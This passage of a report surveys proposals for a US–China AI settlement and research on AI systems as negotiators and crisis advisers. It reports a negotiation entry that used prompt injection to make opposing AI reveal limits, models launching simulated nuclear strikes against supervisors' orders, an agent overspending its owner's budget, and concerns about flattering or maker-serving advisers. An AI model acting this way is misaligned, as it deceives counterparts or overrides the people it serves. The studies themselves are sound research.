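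The monitoring that verifies the deal could also let governments watch their citizens. Under Plan A, inspectors would have physical access to nearly all data passing through AI chips. The plan calls for some services to delete users' data immediately, a practice called zero data retention. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the strict version would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, about a millionth of the up to 100 billion that services with no such protection could use. *Is it Actually a Deal?* also finds no mechanism that would force either government to respect the protection. Plan A would ban new advanced open-weight models, so people could not avoid monitoring by running one on their own computers.

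Kokotajlo thinks the other likely futures are worse for privacy, because under Plan A more companies in more countries would have frontier AI and the public would know how they trained it. He also said the plan would still work fairly well without the ban on open-weight models and with much more data deletion. If he is right, governments could solve much of the privacy problem and keep the deal. Another reader noted that the American government could already spy on conversations with most commercial AI systems if it ignored its own rules. The critic replied that open models at least give people an alternative, as encryption does.

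A reader objected more generally that every plan of this kind has a similar version in which the governments carrying it out keep the power for themselves. The US and Chinese governments might both prefer that version. Kokotajlo answered that a group of governments, some of them democratic, would still be much less dangerous than a single dictator.

MIRI's draft carries a similar risk, since it involves tracking researchers as well as chips. The draft acknowledges that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, and compares this with a future in which, by its estimate, one to ten people control the first superintelligence.

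### How long a deal could last

MIRI's proposed restrictions have no fixed end date. The drafters suggest that governments might lift them once alignment researchers had a long record of success, experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse were in place. According to the announcement of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, this could take decades.

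According to Plan A, no agreement between the two powers is likely to last that long. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 and its successor limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years. In the meantime, chips and algorithms would improve, and a few scattered computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous system. Plan A therefore aims to finish the most important work while the deal is still likely to hold.

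But moving quickly makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Plan A's limit of 100 billion H100-equivalents is nearly 6,000 times the present world total and would take a little over seven years to reach at the recent rate of growth. If the deal then broke down, both countries could use all those chips to race. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this race would be much faster than one without the deal. The added danger is small for someone who already thinks a race would almost certainly end in extinction, but large for someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a shortage of compute to keep progress gradual.

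Mutually Assured Compute Destruction is meant to remove this danger by ensuring that the chips do not outlast the agreement. It would have to work even if one government prepared its exit in secret. Such a threat is less necessary under MIRI's draft, because the Council could cap chip production to prevent stockpiling. However, a country that withdrew after 20 years of the halt would face rivals that had also halted development, so a short period of rapid work might give it a decisive lead.

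The draft relies on sanctions and export controls to discourage this, and members could go further and disrupt a project themselves. Chips might also have a remote switch that the Council controls. Since the Council decides by consensus, a member could presumably stop the others from switching off its own chips. The switch would therefore be more useful against smaller countries than against the United States or China.

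### Building one AI together

Some people would rather have the two countries build superintelligence jointly than agree on limits for separate projects. In the most ambitious version of this proposal, the countries would create a single "consensus" AI that pursued only goals both had approved. This would avoid a contest over who controls the first superintelligence, because neither state would control it alone.

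The proposal would still need most of the verification in the other plans. Each government would have to inspect the shared system's code and training data to check that the other had not given it a hidden loyalty. Each would also have to know that its partner was not secretly using what it had learned from the project to build a better national system. A joint project would therefore still need a limit on outside projects, and both sides would have another reason to want one, since the joint project would lose its value if either side built a better system on its own.

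Timing would favour China because the United States would have to share its methods at the start and, as with atomic knowledge under the Baruch Plan, could not take them back if the partnership failed. China could make the exchange more even by contributing electricity, engineers and refined minerals, but it could withdraw those later.

The two governments would also have to define consensus. An AI that acted only when both approved could develop vaccines and safer reactors, but it could do nothing about Taiwan, where their goals are incompatible. Each country would probably want a national system for such matters, which would revive the race between them in the areas where it is most dangerous. If the two governments did agree on everything, the rest of the world might have more to fear, because the two could also agree to keep the gains for themselves.

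The MIRI researchers object that a joint project does not make alignment easier, since an international team would not know how to do it either. They would eventually allow a globally monitored project, as one possible condition for ending the halt. Plan A also ends with something like joint control. Around 2040, governments give AI systems they trust the final say over the use of nuclear weapons, while people continue to make policy. Countries can give their AI systems different values, and the systems bargain over any conflicts. This avoids writing one set of goals for everybody, but it leaves countries with weak AI systems in a poor bargaining position.

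### Parallel safety work

A much more modest option is for each country to work on safety at home and share what it learns. The two countries could compare tests for dangerous abilities, or ways of stopping an AI agent that has escaped its operators' control. Neither would have to stop training AI models or admit inspectors.

Sharing safety methods can make sense even between rivals, because an accident in one country could harm the other. Suppose the American and Chinese programmes each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster that affects both countries. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%. A new American safety method that halved the risk at home would reduce this to 14.5%. If the United States also gave the method to China, and it worked equally well there, the chance would fall to just under 10%.

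The sum holds only if sharing has no other effects. But better control of AI also makes it more useful to an army, and a government that feels safer may race faster. A test for dangerous abilities can also reveal how to produce them. The two countries could start with methods that have little military value, such as a common way of describing incidents. Parallel work would not remove the main incentive to race, however, so it is better as preparation for a settlement than as a substitute for one.

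### What the two governments have agreed

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China took place in Geneva in May 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them in California. The two sides described them differently. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reported that the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained of American "restrictions and pressure". *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (Bloomberg, 2024) reported that the talks lasted seven hours, produced no concrete agreement and ended without a date for another meeting. The American delegation gave a long presentation on measuring and monitoring AI, which could have been a basis for parallel safety work.

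In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts.

Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again at the White House in September 2026. They agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents. The Americans described the dialogue as being about "super intelligence", while the Chinese described it as being about AI. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

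Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out his aims for the dialogue on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, which is close to parallel safety work. He also warned against illusions about how much the two countries' interests differed.

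Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Under the narrower version, an army could let AI choose targets in a small raid, or run a cyberattack that the army did not consider major, with no human involved. "Involved" is vague, since it could mean that an officer approves each strike or only that one starts the system.

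The Chinese account was more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. This statement describes a proposal by Xi and does not mention military operations, so it is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. Without a written text, neither government could easily show that the other had broken the understanding, and the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons remains firmer, though it covers much less.

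Bessent said the understanding would not affect competition. In the same interview he argued that American companies had to stay ahead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, and he defended the tighter chip restrictions his government had announced three days before the meeting. Plan A would require the United States to accept a tie, while under MIRI's draft it would have to give up its lead altogether.

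The official steps cover only the easiest parts of these proposals. In 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* called for new communication channels, a ban on large training runs, and an agency to enforce the ban. The governments have agreed on a channel, but not on the ban or the agency. MIRI's staged version begins by building confidence and transparency, so the channel and an exchange of tests could count as the start of its first stage. Neither step limits training or requires either country to reveal where its chips are.

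In Plan A, each country first declares its computing infrastructure publicly. This would be a reasonable next test of whether the dialogue is making progress, because satellites and electricity records already reveal most of the largest data centres, so a declaration would give away little new information. A refusal would suggest that inspections are a long way off. Trump and Xi could discuss it at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

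## AI systems as negotiators and advisers: the evidence

Officials preparing for talks on an AI settlement can already ask an AI system to suggest terms, predict the other side's reply or draft a compromise. Evidence on how far to trust its answers comes from board games, bargaining exercises, simulated crises and experiments in political discussion. Most recent studies test large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

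### The board game Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, and the first to hold a majority of its 34 supply centres wins. Players negotiate privately before they move, but nothing makes them keep their promises, and great powers negotiating a treaty face much the same problem.

In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an AI system that plays the game Diplomacy by pairing a small language model with a separate program for planning moves. Meta entered it anonymously in 40 online games with 82 people and reported that it scored more than twice the human average. But *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that attributed Cicero's success mainly to better strategy, not better communication. Cicero's results are therefore weak evidence that an AI system could persuade a rival to agree to a treaty.

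Meta also built Diplodocus, which plays a version of Diplomacy without messages. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects expert players' comments on it. In one game it moved into Austria's home territory early, which players often take as an act of war. One expert suspected that experienced players could raise their average results by copying one of its habits, but hated the idea of throwing away a promising game. A head of government might feel the same about AI advice, since a strategy that does well on average over hundreds of games is less attractive to someone who will negotiate the treaty only once.

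Talk does seem to help human players. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight negotiating tactics in a large set of online games between people. Players who used any of the eight tended to gain more supply centres that game year, with the strongest correlations for discussing concrete moves (0.24) and building rapport (0.20). The correlations are modest, and a player who is doing well may simply have more to talk about. However, eventual winners used the tactics more often than losers even when both held the same number of centres.

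General-purpose language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. Duffy and colleagues had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, though between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid. The two strongest were OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. o3 kept unusually good relations with the other players even as its army grew, and Duffy and colleagues suspected that this made it reluctant to take territory from its friends. When players could not send messages, o3's lead over Kimi K2 grew from 0.65 points, which could easily be chance, to 3.1.

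The instructions mattered at least as much as the choice of model. When Duffy and colleagues told Devstral-Small that holding a position was a wasted turn and that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards", it won nine games out of ten, up from three. A government that asks an AI system for bold options may get them because it asked, whether or not the situation favours them.

Specialised training still helps. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model trained to play Diplomacy without messages, which won 22.3% of its games against a pool of earlier programs that included Cicero. By comparison, seven equally skilled players would each win at most 14.3% of games.

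### Reaching a deal and getting a good one

The game Diplomacy has only one winner, so it cannot test whether AI systems find bargains that benefit both sides. Researchers test this with negotiations over prices, leases and jobs. For the largest such tournament, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues invited 253 people to write instructions for AI negotiators, which all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Each negotiator bargained with every other over a tenancy, a job offer and the price of a chair. The first version of the study covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the published version covers more than 180,000, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

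Vaccaro and colleagues rated each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and competitiveness). Warm negotiators reached agreement more often but gained less from each deal. Dominant negotiators gained more from each deal, though the two sides together created somewhat less value.

Whether a warm or a dominant style is better depends on the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if talks fail. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units. A warm negotiator reaches a deal 90% of the time and gets 45 units from it, while a dominant one reaches a deal 60% of the time and gets 60. If both sides get nothing when talks fail, the warm negotiator averages 40.5 units and the dominant one 36. If the negotiator's own side would still have 30 units, the warm negotiator averages 43.5 and the dominant one 48. These numbers are invented, but a leading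 state might prefer a tougher AI negotiator than a weaker state would for the same reason. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may also matter less when power is very unequal, because a side with poor alternatives may stay at the table however rudely the other behaves.

A good negotiator can sometimes secure both agreement and gain. The AI system in the best all-round entry had instructions to reason step by step about its goals, limits and opponent before making an offer. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than 93% of its competitors, and its opponents were among the most satisfied.

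Another entry claimed the most value by using prompt injection, which means hiding commands in messages so that the other side's AI system obeys them. The commands made opponents reveal what they might accept, and opponents rated it among the worst 4% of negotiators. This might fail against newer models, but a delegation would still be unwise to let an AI system that knows the delegation's bottom line read the other side's messages without protection.

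Since then, several studies have found that models can reach agreement often and still get poor deals. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models. Some agreed at least 97% of the time when a deal was possible, but their scores for capturing the available surplus ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in this group, and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had the lowest, despite agreeing most often. The models also did worse when their opponents gave informative hints, and their estimates of what the opponent wanted did not improve over ten rounds.

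*Mind or Message?* (September 2026) reports a more extreme result. Pairs of AI negotiators agreed 96.2% of the time, but 99.3% of these agreements could have been better for one side without hurting the other. The pairs lost about a fifth of the value they could have created together. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, yet 76.6% of the deals failed to include it. In a treaty, two governments might similarly both want to report AI incidents within a day but settle on a week because each assumes the other wants longer.

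Agreement becomes harder with more parties. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (October 2026), AI negotiators met repeatedly in groups and reached agreement in 31% to 53% of cases, depending on the set-up. The agreement rate was higher with one method of tracking whom to trust, at 53% rather than 47% in one setting and 45% rather than 36.5% in another, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the improvement may not be real. This experiment is closer to a settlement among many states than the two-party studies are, and its results are less encouraging.

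More capable models seem to bargain better. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested supply contracts in which one side had private information. More capable models captured more of the surplus and were less likely to sign contracts that left them worse off than no deal. Bargaining style also affects results. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), o3 opened with ambitious demands and then made concessions to close, which gave it a high share of the surplus and many deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a buyer, gave up two-thirds of what was left to bargain over in each round and ended with only 24% of the surplus.

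The few direct comparisons with people give mixed results:

- In one *PieArena* (2026) exercise, with 68 human participants or sessions, people got 39.7% of the surplus and the language model got the rest. In another, with 40, people did slightly better, but the difference could be chance.
- *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with several leading models. Groups of people and groups of models created similar total surpluses. The models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and met more refusals, according to a summary in *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026).
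- In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people selling and buying at prices around $230,000 settled near the middle of the bargaining range. Small models often revealed their limits early, against instructions, and some settled at the seller's minimum whichever side they were on.

The third comparison tested small models from 2025, which are a poor guide to today's best models, so the weakness it showed may be out of date. Missed joint gains are a more current concern, because researchers were still finding them in September 2026.

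AI systems have also bargained with real money. Walmart began using one in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents trading employees' belongings in December 2025 made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Agents can exceed their instructions, though. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes one that paid $900 for an iPhone when its owner had hoped to spend $500. In talks over warheads or data centres, a diplomat would have to justify a similar concession to a parliament.

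### Simulated crises

Talks on a settlement might take place during a confrontation, so it matters how models behave under threat. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models of that period act as the leaders of invented nations. All five escalated at first, though violent and nuclear actions were rare. Except for GPT-4, the models seldom reduced tensions, even in neutral scenarios. People in similar exercises tend to be more cautious. The researchers suggested that the models had learned from scholarship that deals more with how conflicts escalate than with how they subside, but did not test this explanation.

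Later models have not clearly solved the problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models. Some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the danger.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran the most detailed of these experiments. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation made a model's action more severe than intended, and only that model knew it was an accident.

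| Model | Record against other models, no deadline | Record against other models, with a deadline | Games in which it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses | 79% |

Eight of the options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose one. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may not teach models to give in, or that they treat every concession as ruinous for their reputation. The game itself may be another reason, because every contest ended with a winner and so offered no shared surplus to make a compromise worthwhile.

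GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and far more aggressive in games with one. Each deadline was part of a different scenario, so Payne cannot fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The result is still a reason for caution about AI advice near the expiry of a temporary treaty, when a government that expects worse terms might already be tempted to act.

Opponents backed down only a quarter of the time after a nuclear threat or strike. If AI advisers behaved like this in a real crisis, threats to sabotage a rival's data centres could provoke the rival instead of restraining it.

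The models also used their reputations. When little was at stake, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time. At the middle levels of escalation, however, it went further than announced in 70% of cases, and its opponents did not adapt. Governments hope to build trust by starting with small agreements, such as the US–China channel for reporting AI incidents. Payne's games suggest that an AI system's record on small promises may be weak evidence of what it will do when the stakes are high.

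Payne did not have people play the same games, but he cites a 2024 experiment in which language models handled a US–China crisis much more aggressively than national security experts did. The models' responses also changed substantially when the scenario described the crisis differently.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with groups of American MBA students in simulations about the Arctic, the Middle East, a wildfire, and tensions between the United States, China and Taiwan. Both chose from the same lists of economic, security and political actions. In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second round, this fell to between 16% and 33%.

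The second figure is remarkably low. Each list had three to six options, so a random choice would match the students' 17% to 33% of the time. But disagreement with the students does not show that the models chose badly, since nobody knows which actions would have worked. Both models and students chose more severe actions in the second round, yet Solopova and colleagues found that the models still explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation. An official should therefore judge AI advice by the action it recommends, not by its tone.

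### Advice on arms control

Crisis simulations test what a model does once a dispute has become dangerous. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether models would recommend joining an agreement to prevent such a crisis. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios with real countries as the decision-makers, 25 of them on arms control. They asked eight models every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

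In the arms control scenarios, GLM-4.7 declined to cooperate 72% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69%. ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, cooperated 59% of the time and GPT-5.2 56%. A model's behaviour in a crisis poorly predicted its advice on treaties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis and never chose to use nuclear weapons, but it refused arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

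These refusals may exaggerate the models' opposition to treaties, because the only choices were to cooperate or not. When Jensen and colleagues reran a few prompts with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14. This is probably the most relevant finding for an AI settlement, where governments would rarely face a simple yes or no and would instead be deciding how many inspections to accept, in what order, and in return for what.

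The answers were also unstable. All five answers matched on 65% of arms control prompts and only 43% of crisis prompts. Even a model that gave its preferred answer 85% of the time would give five matching answers on only about 44% of prompts, so the 43% figure is less bad than it sounds. The more serious problem is that on 24% of crisis prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The order of the options also affected the answers. Llama 4 Maverick chose whichever arms control option came second 65% of the time, even though the researchers shuffled the order. A government using such a system should at least ask the same question several times and in different ways.

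The language a model works in may also affect what it recommends. Jensen and colleagues used only English, but they cite a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. American and Chinese officials using the same model in their own languages might therefore get different advice.

In crises, the models chose nuclear threats or strikes 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some of the models' explanations cited real ones, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. An earlier CSIS test, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), found that older models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. In the newer test, the United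 States had the lowest rate of nuclear options and China's was just below Britain's. The two tests used different questions, but the change suggests that one generation's leanings may not carry over to the next.

Neither benchmark includes answers from human experts, so nobody can say whether experienced diplomats would be more consistent.

### Drafting a common position

An AI system might be more useful as a mediator than as an adviser to one side. Human mediators often work from a single draft that they revise until both sides can accept it. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators went through 23 drafts before Egypt and Israel agreed.

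The best-known AI system for helping a group find common ground is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. One language model drafts several group statements from participants' written opinions. Another predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system presents the one with the broadest predicted support. Participants criticise that draft, and the system revises it.

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published the main experiment in 2024. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) recounts that the 5,734 British residents who took part rated the system's statements above those of human mediators for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. The revised statements also took account of minority criticisms. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), slightly more than 56% of participants preferred the AI statements. This is a modest advantage, and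 the human mediators were not professional diplomats.

Participants in this experiment had little reason to hide what they thought, but governments in a negotiation have reason to. Suppose one state wants 20 inspections a year and another wants 100, and a drafting system proposes the midpoint of 60. If the second state claims to want 180, the midpoint rises to the 100 it actually wants. The first state would expect this and might claim to want none. A good human mediator tries to detect such exaggeration, and an AI mediator would have to do the same.

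Agreement can also be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites the objection that a system built to maximise consensus may undermine people's freedom to argue for their own views. The system's designers also have to choose which kind of agreement counts and whose opinions to learn from, and at an international negotiation these choices would be political. Jensen and colleagues cite a study of UN Security Council records in which language models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. Governments that the system disfavoured would have good reason to reject it, or at least to insist on inspecting it first.

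*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) uses a broader notion of common ground, which includes statements that people accept for the sake of discussion without deeply believing them, and even a clear account of their remaining disagreements. This might suit diplomats well, since they often circulate drafts that mark disputed wording to be resolved later. A system that reduced 200 disputed passages to 20 would be useful even if it couldn't resolve the rest.

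*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine looks for agreement among people who already know the subject and does not inform them. Few citizens or ministers know much about chip monitoring, so someone would have to brief them first. Participants also have to read and respond as the discussion develops, so *Habermolt* (2026) explores giving each person an AI representative that deliberates on their behalf. This could let far more people take part in decisions about a settlement, but each of them would have to trust their representative. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people, especially those already sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help run it.

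### In foreign ministries

The documented uses of AI in diplomacy are more ordinary. The US State Department publishes a list of the ways it uses AI. Its staff can use an internal chatbot, StateChat, to help summarise and draft documents, and the department has used machine learning to help decide which old diplomatic cables to declassify.

These tools can affect a negotiation even though they do not bargain for anyone. A minister who reads only a summary of a Chinese proposal depends on the summary to include the important qualifications. Payne writes that foreign policy establishments are also exploring AI for crisis decisions and planning. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues point out that such promises do not stop AI from shaping the assessments and options those people see.

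### From games to treaty talks

The experiments differ most from real negotiations in that researchers usually decide in advance what everything is worth. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, the instructions for a model representing a nation make points the only measure of its performance. A government has no such score. Its ministers may disagree about how much a year's lead in AI is worth, change their minds during the talks, or accept a deal that their legislature then rejects. An AI system could excel at maximising points but be poor at working out what a country wants. *TradeWar* (2026), a test of trade negotiation, states that its simplified setting is not intended for real policy recommendations.

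Test results also go out of date quickly. Jensen and colleagues published in August 2026, eleven months after Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out and eight months after GPT-5.2. A ministry would also give its system classified documents, special instructions and other software, any of which could change its behaviour. The ministry would have to retest the whole system after each update.

The people in these experiments were students, members of the public, online players and, in one case, national security experts, not heads of government with a treaty at stake. Most of the studies tested models acting alone, whereas a leader would more likely read a model's advice, discuss it with advisers who might disagree, and then decide. A more informative experiment would have former diplomats negotiate a mock AI treaty, some with AI advice and some without, and would make them find out for themselves what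 the other side valued.

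## Bargaining with AI advice, equal and unequal

Governments will probably take AI advice into treaty talks before anyone runs such an experiment. If both sides have equally good advisers, neither gains an edge, but the advice could still make a deal more or less likely. The effect depends on what would otherwise stop them from agreeing: overconfidence, hidden information, promises that one side would later break, or a failure to think of good terms.

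### How equally good advisers could help

Better forecasts could reduce overconfidence. Suppose two states that value income linearly are racing for 100 units, and the race costs each 10. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 units from racing, and no division of 100 units can satisfy both. If both trust forecasts that lower these estimates to 55%, each expects 45 units, so a settlement can give each state that much and still have 10 units left to divide.

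There is some evidence that AI advice improves people's forecasts. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which it did so even when researchers had told the AI system to be overconfident. But to estimate a disagreement point, negotiators must forecast what would happen if the talks failed, which is harder. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, covers questions about whether an event will happen by a certain date, and expects conditional questions to need significant further work.

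Better information about a rival's strength could also make bluffing harder. *AI prediction services and risks of war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a finding that states with reconnaissance satellites are significantly less likely to enter high-casualty disputes. But it argues that better forecasts may not have this effect, because a state that wants better terms has reason to keep its rival guessing and may respond with new kinds of secrecy. The essay predicts that AI forecasts will make war less likely between a great power and a small one, but have little effect between two great powers. Rival governments might also trust only their own national forecasts.

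More information can even do harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some games an informed AI system leaves a defender worse off than no AI would. To see how this can happen, suppose a rival would gain 10 units from attacking a weak state and lose 20 from attacking a strong one. If it thinks a state is equally likely to be weak or strong, it would lose 5 units on average by attacking, so it holds back. If AI lets strong states prove their strength, they do so, and the rival infers that the silent states are weak and attacks them. Weak states would be safer if everyone had promised to reveal nothing, but strong states would be tempted to break that promise.

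AI advisers could also help by finding trades that people miss. CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* used AI to explore possible peace terms for Ukraine. In the best direct test, *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a bargaining game in groups of three. They traded coloured chips, which each player valued differently, without seeing each other's values. Everyone in a group had access to the same kind of AI help. An "advisor" suggested moves, a "coach" commented on the player's own plan, and a "delegate" moved without asking.

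Groups without AI, from an earlier study, captured 54% of the possible gains. Access to the advisor raised this by 0.6 percentage points and access to the coach by 2.6, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The delegate raised it by 8.4 points. The abstract calls this increase significant, but it no longer meets the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for testing three kinds of help.

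Trades that began with the advisor's help created about 20% more value than trades players devised alone, but players often changed or ignored its advice and returned to cautious swaps that looked fair. They had only 60 seconds a turn, and the model used about ten of them, so officials with weeks to consider a proposal might use the advice better. Letting AI act for the negotiator had the most promising result, but governments are least likely to use that kind of help because they are unlikely to let AI sign a treaty for them.

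Finally, an adviser could read a draft as a hostile lawyer would, looking for ways to defeat its purpose while obeying its wording. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, sets a lower limit for further training of an older model than for a new training run. Without that rule, a developer could build a powerful model in several steps that were each legal. Closing such gaps helps with the commitment problem because it makes violations easier to recognise, but it does not make anyone willing to punish them. A government can also use an adviser to find loopholes it wants to keep.

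### How equally good advisers could do harm

An adviser that flatters leaders would make them overconfident, and if both sides had one, both would demand more. In the race for 100 units, flattery could push both estimates from 55% back up to 70% and destroy the deal. An adviser that was overconfident rather than flattering would have a similar effect. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) finds that people do not discount overconfident AI advice enough. It also warns that people can make worse decisions even when their beliefs are more accurate, because they feel surer and invest too much. The improvement in forecasts from an overconfident assistant may therefore not lead to better decisions.

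Leaders might learn to discount a bad adviser if they could see its mistakes. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people learned how reliable an AI assistant was only when they heard the right answer afterwards. Treaty negotiators rarely do, because a government that signs never learns how it would have done in the race.

The benefit of speed is less clear. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that leaders in a crisis often need to slow events down to let tempers cool. Fast planning could also make each side more afraid that the other will strike first. However, speed is valuable when a shift in power is about to close the bargaining range. Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) reports on a peace-building organisation that tries to get agreements early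 in a conflict, before positions harden, and hopes AI can speed this up. States would probably do best to draft agreements quickly but take their time deciding whether to accept them.

An AI adviser could also serve the company or government that made it. An AI company that would lose money from a limit on training could train its model to exaggerate the difficulty of verification. Both governments might then think no reliable deal was possible. Equal access would not remove this danger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that suppliers could influence a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides use the same models.

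If both governments used the same model, they might make the same mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from accuracy, because a crowd's forecasts lose much of their value when everyone privately consults one source. The survey of AI forecasting reports that discussion improved accuracy between different models but not between copies of one model.

Two states can still reach an agreement when they share a mistake about who will win, but the mistake can change the terms. In the race for 10,000 units between two cautious states, suppose the odds are even but both sides' advisers give the United States an 80% chance. Under Nash's rule, China would then get about 2,150 units instead of 5,000. Shared mistakes about technical facts could be worse. If both advisers wrongly concluded that nobody could fake a chip's reported location, both governments might base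 a treaty on that conclusion, and neither would have a reason to object.

AI could also make bluffing more convincing, which would worsen the problem of private information. The evidence is mixed. Some small models in *LLM Rationalis?* revealed their limits, but in Payne's crisis games Claude Sonnet 4 often went further than it had announced. If both governments know that AI can write a convincing bluff, they may also start to disbelieve honest warnings.

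### When one side has the better adviser

In the race for 10,000 units at even odds, each state would accept as little as 100 units, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between 1% and 99% to no deal. A state with a much better AI adviser could work out how little the other would accept while hiding its own minimum. It could then take 9,800 units and leave its partner 200, which is still twice the partner's minimum.

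A large advantage in skill need not lead to such an extreme result. Economists sometimes extend Nash's rule by giving more weight to the more skilful bargainer's gain. If the weights are 80% and 20%, the better-advised state gets about 7,500 units. It has little reason to fight for the rest, because on the model's logarithmic scale, going from 7,500 to 9,900 would benefit it much less than the same units benefit its partner. This would not apply to a state that valued every unit equally.

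Very lopsided terms are also less secure, so a settlement meant to last should meet a higher standard than being better than no deal. A state with 200 units can do little to punish a partner that has 9,800, so it may lose even the small share it was promised.

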